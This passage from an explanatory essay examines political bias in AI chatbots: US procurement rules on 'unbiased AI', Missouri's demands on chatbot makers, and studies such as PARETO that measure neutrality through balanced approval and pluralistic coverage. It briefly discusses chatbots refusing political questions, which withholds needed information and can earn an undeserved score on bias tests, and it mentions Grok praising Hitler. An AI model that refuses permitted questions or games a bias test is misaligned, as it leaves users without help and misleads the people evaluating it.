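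Chatbots differ from newspapers in a way that matters for these results, because they can give each user a different answer. Timoneda and the Algorithms+Elections Project found that chatbots do this to varying degrees. A newspaper prints one edition for everybody and has to decide whom to please, but a single chatbot company could serve both sides. The market might then have few openly partisan chatbots and still produce plenty of partisan answers. Even a careful user would find it hard to compare the answers given to each side, because she would see only her own.

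Most of the large chatbot companies offer a free version and compete mainly on what their models can do, so they have less reason to adopt different political viewpoints to avoid competing on price. Politics is also a small part of what people want from a chatbot. A reader might buy a newspaper for its politics, but someone who uses AI mostly for work will probably put up with an irritating answer about taxes if the model writes the best code. This favours large general-purpose companies and leaves models with a particular political viewpoint to the people who care most about politics.

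Owners may influence the political slant of chatbots more than they did that of newspapers, since customer demand hardly explains why Grok's answers changed after Musk objected to them. But a newspaper editor who wants a more conservative editorial page can commission one, whereas xAI's instructions moved some of Grok's answers in the opposite direction from what the company intended.

### The government as a customer

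In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order does not restrict what companies sell to other customers, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market. But the large developers sell much the same models to agencies and to the public, so rules for federal purchases can also affect the models the public uses.

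The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Trump associates every ideology named in the order with the left.

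Both principles require someone to judge the answers. The government that demands truthfulness also publishes the CDC's page on autism and vaccines. An official who relied on that page could argue that a model should express uncertainty about a link that dozens of studies have failed to find.

The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An employee could therefore ask for the conservative case against a tax and get it. The order also lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results.

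It is less clear whether an agency could buy a chatbot with an openly conservative default. If the maker published its instructions, the product might qualify for the exception for disclosed judgements, but it would hardly be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. A progressive chatbot would face the same difficulty, and the order's explicit criticism of diversity programmes would be a further obstacle.

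#### What vendors have to show

The president's Office of Management and Budget turned these principles into instructions for agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every agency seeking to buy a language model to ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, the results of bias tests, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Such changes could include adapting a model to China's rules on "core socialist values".

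Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it, and it isn't binding for national security systems. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The choice of test makes self-evaluation a bigger problem. The budget office gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test. Such a test can miss one-sided answers to open questions, as Claude Opus 4.8's results showed, so a vendor could honestly report an excellent score while its model regularly gave agency staff one-sided answers.

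#### How the contract terms changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 trying to write the principles into a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have banned contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, without the exception for judgements that users request or can see. Read literally, the draft could have stopped a vendor from supplying a debate-practice tool that argues one side.

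In June, GSA removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and agreed to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Contractors still objected. Many resell or adapt other companies' models, and a trade coalition told GSA that such firms generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality", according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The complaint was reasonable, given how unevenly Grok responded to its own maker's instructions.

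GSA dropped most of the political language from the version it issued in late September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the ban on partisan judgements is gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. If the government ends an order because of a contractor's failings, the contractor pays no more than 25 percent of the order's value toward removing the model.

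The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The word "unsolicited" implies that a viewpoint is acceptable when the user asks for it. A partisan default is riskier, even if the vendor discloses it, because an agency could count each answer as unsolicited. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret "ideological content" in very different ways, as Will reported in *'Hallelujah'* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause reduced officials' opportunity to put political pressure on vendors but didn't eliminate it.

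The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when a language model handles government data and is a material part of the purchase. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Trump's order remains in force, so agencies must still buy only models that follow the two principles, even though GSA's clause no longer lists them.

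These rules give a large developer a reason to keep its default responses neutral, or at least to score well on tests of neutrality. A small company like Gab has little reason to change unless it hopes to sell to agencies. A developer could also offer a neutral version to the government and a partisan one to the public, much as xAI did for businesses.

Losing government business is a real threat, however. The Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI shortly before Trump signed the order, Roose noted. In early 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Washington Times. That dispute was about how the government could use the model, not about the model's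 political lean, but it showed other vendors how quickly they could lose a customer of this size.

Some lawyers doubt that the order is constitutional. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Roose that withholding federal money from companies whose models produce disfavoured answers looked like unconstitutional "jawboning", or using official threats to make private companies change what they publish. Officials involved in the order replied that they were stopping developers from slanting their models. A buyer can normally insist on a product that suits its needs, and an agency has good reason not to want political opinions in a summary of flood insurance claims. Lakier's objection is stronger if officials use contracts to change what a chatbot tells the public.

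### Missouri's demands

State officials can also pressure companies that don't sell to them. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Trump last.

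Bailey argued that the companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer protection law by advertising neutral facts and delivering propaganda. He demanded that they explain whether they trained their models to treat political viewpoints differently, and that they hand over all internal records on how they selected or censored inputs. He also suggested they might lose the federal legal protection that websites have for content their users create.

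The ranking is poor evidence that a company deceived its customers, though a company that sells a chatbot as neutral while secretly training it to favour one party could well be deceiving them. Bailey cited facts in Trump's favour, such as moving the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. How much weight to give that relative to other things a president said or did is a judgement, so a ranking of presidents can't be correct in the way a date can. The libertarian magazine Reason pointed out that Bailey's office also accused chatbots of "radical rhetoric" about the country's founding without giving any examples.

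Free-speech lawyers thought the companies would win in court. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes Lakier's view that Bailey could not threaten a consumer protection case to change what chatbots say about the president. In the main precedent, *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its political views. Kazaryan and Haek noted that Bailey himself had backed a case accusing the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies in this way.

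There is little sign that Missouri took the matter further. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but over ChatGPT's effect on children, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). A demand for records can still have an effect without a lawsuit. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that an attorney general could use embarrassing internal emails to shame companies into changing their policies, and that legal protection matters little if companies would rather appease officials than fight them.

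Bailey's stated concern was antisemitism, but he had not written to xAI when Platformer published its article, although Grok had praised Hitler only days earlier. Such selective pressure favours some viewpoints over others. If a company expects trouble only when its chatbot criticises the party in power, it has a commercial reason to make the chatbot lean towards that party, whatever its customers want.

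## Can one model serve people who disagree?

A company that wants customers on both sides of politics could try to build one model that they all accept. No answer can be completely neutral, but a developer can ask people who disagree whether an answer treats their side fairly. This method worked well on questions of value in an experiment with American users, but it is a poor guide to questions of fact.

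### Neutrality as equal approval

In a 2025 post for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested asking people on each side of an issue whether a chatbot's answer fairly includes their view, given that it may include other views too. He based the idea on Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree that the article presents their views accurately, even if they still disagree with one another. Like Rawls, he rejected neutrality of effect, because a model trained never to change anyone's political opinions might hide good arguments or even lie.

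Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a precise definition in May. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' average approval of answer y to question x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer first discards every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other side no less. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x). From these, the developer chooses the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides:

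$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

Here are three invented answers to the question of whether to abolish the electoral college.

| Answer | Approval from people who would abolish it | Approval from people who would keep it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for abolition | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gives the case for each side | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Gives some history and avoids the question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

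The developer discards the evasive answer, even though it has the smallest gap, because both sides prefer the two-sided one. The argument for abolition stays on the frontier because no other answer pleases abolitionists as much. Of the two remaining answers, the two-sided one has the smaller gap, so it is the neutral answer. A developer who looked only at the gap would have chosen the evasive answer.

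Two other measures of imbalance are the ratio of the two scores and the lower of the two. Stray and colleagues show that if the frontier is continuous and some answers favour each side, all three measures lead to the same point, where the sides approve equally. With only a few answers to choose from, the measures can lead to different answers. Suppose the frontier contains just two answers, scoring (0.70, 0.60) and (0.58, 0.62). The second has the smaller gap, but choosing it lowers one side's score by 12 points and raises the other's by only 2. A developer who wanted the lower score to be as high as possible would choose the first. In the team's data, the choice of measure made little difference.

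### The PARETO study

To test whether real answers can meet this definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 disputed American policies, including abortion, carbon taxes and the electoral college, and collected ten questions about each, almost all adapted from real Reddit posts. The questions ranged from strongly in favour of the policy to strongly against it. Five models answered every question in their default manner. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer, which condensed the two arguments into paragraphs of equal length. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words or fewer.

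The team then recruited 7,434 Americans. Each person gave a position on four of the issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval from people on the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue, and how often each kind of answer met the definition.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it met the definition |
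|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 of 20 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 of 20 |

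People gave the highest scores to answers that took their own side, but each side scored the balanced answer only about 6 points (8 percent) lower. When the team asked people whether an answer was fair instead of whether they approved of it, the gap was 2 percent or less. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's pleased both sides almost equally on average, but only because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Both sides gave it lower average scores than Claude's default and the balanced answer, so it also resembles the evasive answer in the invented example. Grok's default was on the frontier for only one issue.

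The balanced answer did modestly better than the best default, Claude's, scoring 4 points higher with conservatives and 1 point lower with liberals. A developer whose model already gives careful answers may therefore gain little from a fixed two-sided format, while GPT-5.4's default had more room to improve.

Results for single issues are less certain than these averages. About 186 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, or roughly 93 per side if the sides were equal in size. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides would have a margin of error of about 0.09, so some of the 20 winners may have won by chance. The team also averaged over all ten questions on an issue, so answers that favoured liberals could have cancelled out answers that favoured conservatives.

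#### Harder questions and harder issues

Answers to charged questions, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", received lower approval than answers to neutral questions on the same issue. This matters because people often ask about politics when they are annoyed. Participants were also rating answers to other people's questions, and someone who had asked in anger might be less forgiving of a reply that included a paragraph on the other side's view.

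The drop in approval for balanced answers varied greatly by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the liberal one. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". A company that cared mainly about customers like these would have a reason to sell separate models.

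But few people would fit neatly into such a company's market. Most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general left–right divide. Many conservatives would therefore disagree with a consistently conservative chatbot on at least one issue. A shared model avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on assumptions about which positions go together.

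### Refusing to answer

The simplest way for one model to serve people who disagree is to decline political questions. Fisher and colleagues describe refusal as safe, fair and easy to understand, but it frustrates users and can withhold information they need. A member of a minority group who asks about their legal rights, for example, would get no help. A milder version gives related information without answering the question, but this can still imply a position. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30 percent, the reply may sound like an endorsement of that share.

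A model that refuses to answer can score better on a bias test than it should. As Timoneda points out, a model that always refuses can get the same middling average as one that gives balanced answers. Anthropic trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and a model that always refused would also meet that standard. Equal approval is a better way to tell refusal from balance, because people on both sides would probably prefer a useful answer to none, but PARETO didn't include refusals, so it didn't test this.

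When a model does have to refuse, it should say why and offer an alternative. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred such refusals to flat ones.

### Covering the full range of views

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways a model can reflect disagreement. It can give the whole range of reasonable answers at once, adopt a particular perspective on request, or vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. They call the first approach Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of ideas that the public considers acceptable.

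Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how close current models come to covering that range. They asked 1,208 Americans for their opinions on 60 questions, grouped them by which statements they agreed and disagreed with, and counted each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated how well the answer represented them at least 4 out of 5 on average. Coverage is the share of viewpoints covered.

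On gun control, for example, the team found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and people with one mixed position (5 percent) would cover two of the six viewpoints, or 33 percent. Weighted by the number of people who hold each viewpoint, its coverage would be 66 percent.

Without weighting, the eight models' average coverage scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, so a typical question had about six viewpoints and a typical answer represented two or three. Even combining the best parts of all eight models' answers would raise coverage to only 0.69.

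When a group is small, one person's rating can change the unweighted score a lot. The website for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* gives an example about carbon emissions with groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. The group of three, which wanted regulation that takes account of the economy, accounts for a third of the score. If its members rated an answer 5, 5 and 2, the average would be 4 and the answer would count as covering their view. If one person changed the 2 to a 1, the average would fall below 4 and the answer would no longer count.

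#### Does wider coverage look more biased?

Seven of the models also appeared in the earlier rating study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Among these, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with wider coverage tended to have more perceived slant (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and a slant score on which lower numbers mean further left). With only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The idea is still plausible, because a bland centrist answer may offend nobody but represent few people, while an answer that includes several strong opinions gives readers more to object to.

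Stray and colleagues make a different criticism, that coverage can only improve as an answer gets longer. People may dislike a long list of opinions, and adding one group's view can reduce another group's approval. A model can also pad its answer with opinions that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of an answer's views that people support. If people hold four views and an answer gives six, three of which match, its coverage is 75 percent and its validity is 50 percent.

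The range of views a model covers may also depend on the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models covered a narrower range once a user's belief was known.

### Several models behind one interface

Viewpoint models can also be parts of a shared chatbot. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six copies of a small model, each on news or social media from the left, centre or right. When a user asked a question, each "community model" wrote a comment, and a larger main model used the comments in one of three ways.

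To cover the range of views, the main model summarised all six comments. To adopt a perspective that the user had named, it picked the most suitable comment and answered from that. To match a population, it worked out how likely each answer would be after reading each comment, then averaged the results:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i$$

Here dᵢ is the set of answer probabilities based on community model i, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. Suppose there are two communities of equal size, and the main model recommends abolishing the electoral college with a probability of 0.8 after one community model's comment and 0.3 after the other's. The average, 0.55, may match the public as a whole, but each person who asks for a single recommendation still hears only one side.

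Summarising the comments increased coverage of relevant values by an average of 68.5 percent. Telling a model to reflect diverse perspectives was less reliable and often produced a stock "on one hand, on the other" reply. The design also let the team add a missing community without retraining the main model, even if that model belonged to another company.

The main weakness of using community models is the assumption that each one speaks for its community. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls this assumption strong and difficult to test. A model trained on partisan social media may represent the people who post most, and their arguments may embarrass others on their side. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that running several models for every question also makes a chatbot slower and more complicated,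 and instead proposes training a single model to give several perspectives.

Stray and colleagues used a simpler version of the same design for their balanced answers, with one model writing both sides' arguments and then combining them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) instead proposes showing the user several voices without merging them. Users would see more clearly where each argument came from, but they would have more to read.

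### Does balance favour the stronger side?

Equal treatment can help whoever already has the advantage. Fisher and colleagues compare a chatbot that takes no position to a country that stays neutral in a war, because neutrality often benefits the stronger nation. Andrew Hall likewise told Harrison that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

Stray and colleagues give three replies. Less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a minority as much weight as the majority. Favouring the weaker side could drive the stronger side to other sources of information, which would make every later dispute harder to settle. People also disagree about which side has more power.

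The argument about minorities is only partly convincing, because a small group isn't always weak. Opponents of a new tax on a profitable industry may be few but rich, and equal approval would give them more influence over the answer than their numbers justify. The argument about trust is better, because a chatbot that favours the weaker side can't help that side persuade people who have stopped using the chatbot.

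Equal approval could also reward the side that is harder to please. Suppose conservatives distrusted AI and therefore rated every answer 10 points lower than they otherwise would. A fair answer would then show a gap of 10 points, and a developer could close the gap only by tilting the answer to the right. PARETO offers some reassurance, since the balanced answer's average gap was only 1 point. But its participants had nothing to gain by giving low ratings, whereas activists might if they knew a company was training its model on their scores.

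### Who counts as a side?

PARETO divided people into supporters and opponents of a policy, which leaves out anyone with a third position. Wikipedia's editors have to decide which views are too marginal to include, and a chatbot faces the same decision on far more questions.

Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which views to include by how many people hold them. If an answer has room for k sides and the population is n, every like-minded group of at least n/k people is entitled to representation. In the carbon example, with 60 people and three sides, a group would need 20 members. The 49 supporters of strict rules would qualify, but the 8 opponents of regulation would not. They would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for at least eight sides. Stray suggested in a 2025 post that three to five groups may be the practical limit, so a view held by 13 percent of people could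 be left out.

A developer could lower the threshold for groups that a policy affects directly. But someone would then have to judge who is affected, which is often part of the dispute. The result also depends on which population the developer chooses, as it does when companies pool feedback.

### Where balance should stop

False balance means presenting opposing claims as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one of them. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to reporters' reasonable habit of giving both sides, which they sometimes apply to facts as well as opinions. It also cites evidence that repeating a false claim can sway an audience even when a fact-check is attached.

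If a developer applies equal approval to a factual question, it can favor a false answer. In an invented example, a chatbot is asked, "Do vaccines cause autism?" An accurate answer, that large studies have found no link, might score 0.90 with people who accept the evidence and 0.20 with people who don't. A false answer, that scientists remain divided, might score 0.45 and 0.50. Both are on the frontier, but the false answer has a much smaller gap. A kinder version of the accurate answer might raise the doubters' approval to 0.35, but the false answer would still have the smaller gap.

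Stray and colleagues limit their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and leave out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They still expect equal approval to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They haven't tested this, and the vaccine example shows that it could fail because people who believe a false claim won't object to it.

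They also argue that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that people disagree about which sources to trust. That is true of many disputes, but it doesn't make every factual claim in them uncertain. An answer to "Should schools require vaccination?" can separate facts from values, as the training examples suggested earlier do, by starting with the evidence on the vaccines and then giving each side's case with equal care.

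The developer should use approval ratings to improve the part about values, but not to change the factual passage. If opponents of mandates still rate the answer lower than supporters do because it says vaccines don't cause autism, the developer should accept the gap. If a factual point is uncertain, such as how far a particular mandate would raise vaccination rates, the answer should describe the evidence and its limits rather than choose a midpoint between the two sides' claims.

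A chatbot can still discuss a false belief with someone who holds it. Stray argues in a 2025 post that a chatbot talking to a flat-earther should include the best arguments for a flat earth, in the hope that the arguments for a round one will be more convincing. Similarly, a chatbot could explain to a worried parent why the timing of childhood vaccines makes a link with autism seem plausible, then present the evidence against a link.

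Some current models seem able to keep to the scientific evidence when users doubt it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* reports 2026 tests of three models in which users expressed scepticism about science. None of the models moved towards false balance, and a Llama model nearly tripled its use of language asserting the scientific consensus. This response may be accurate but unpersuasive, since repeating a conclusion more firmly gives a sceptic no new information.

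Complaints about false balance were rare in PARETO. They appeared in 10 percent of the comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, compared with 6 percent for default answers. But people disliked balanced answers less often, so the complaint came up in about 4 of every 1,000 ratings for each kind of answer. This is encouraging for questions of value, the only kind the study covered.

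### When an openly partisan model is legitimate

Stray and colleagues want some widely used models that people on all sides trust. They don't argue that every model should be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for building some models for advocacy or activism.

Debate practice is the easiest case. A student preparing to defend the electoral college needs an opponent who argues for abolition and doesn't keep conceding points. A general chatbot can do this without being partisan by default. OpenAI says in its Model Spec that its models should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". The student knows the argument is one-sided because she asked for it, and she can also ask for the other side.

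An advocacy group can also reasonably run a partisan chatbot. Visitors to a trade union's website expect the union's view of labour law, just as they would from its leaflets. Such a chatbot may even explain that view better than a neutral one. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought people should meet opposing opinions "in their most plausible and persuasive form", and a paragraph in a balanced summary may be too short to present an argument that way.

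The group should label the chatbot clearly and hold it to the same factual standard as any other. A union's chatbot can leave out the employers' case, but it shouldn't invent wage figures. However, Fisher and colleagues note that biased content can cause harm even when users know about the bias. The risk is greater if the chatbot uses personal information to choose the argument most likely to persuade each person. OpenAI's rules prohibit helping with "targeted manipulation of political views", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger thezvi.

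A partisan default is much harder to justify in a public school or a benefits office, where people have little choice about which chatbot they use, than in a commercial product they choose freely. Hall told Harrison that separate models could lower the stakes, because no company would be dictating values to everyone. But he questioned whether it is good for people to use an AI that "only tells you things you already believe".

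Even a partisan model that users choose freely will get questions that its viewpoint doesn't answer. Stray gives the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed by Armenia and Azerbaijan. Research he cites found that models' answers about which country it belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. An American conservative outlook doesn't settle the matter, so the maker of a conservative chatbot would still need a sensible default for this and thousands of other disputes.

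An openly partisan model might also earn the other side's trust. Stray and colleagues point to peace negotiations, where mediators with close ties to the conflict sometimes succeed. Researchers could test this by labelling a chatbot as conservative, asking it to explain both sides of an issue, and having liberals judge whether it described their view fairly.
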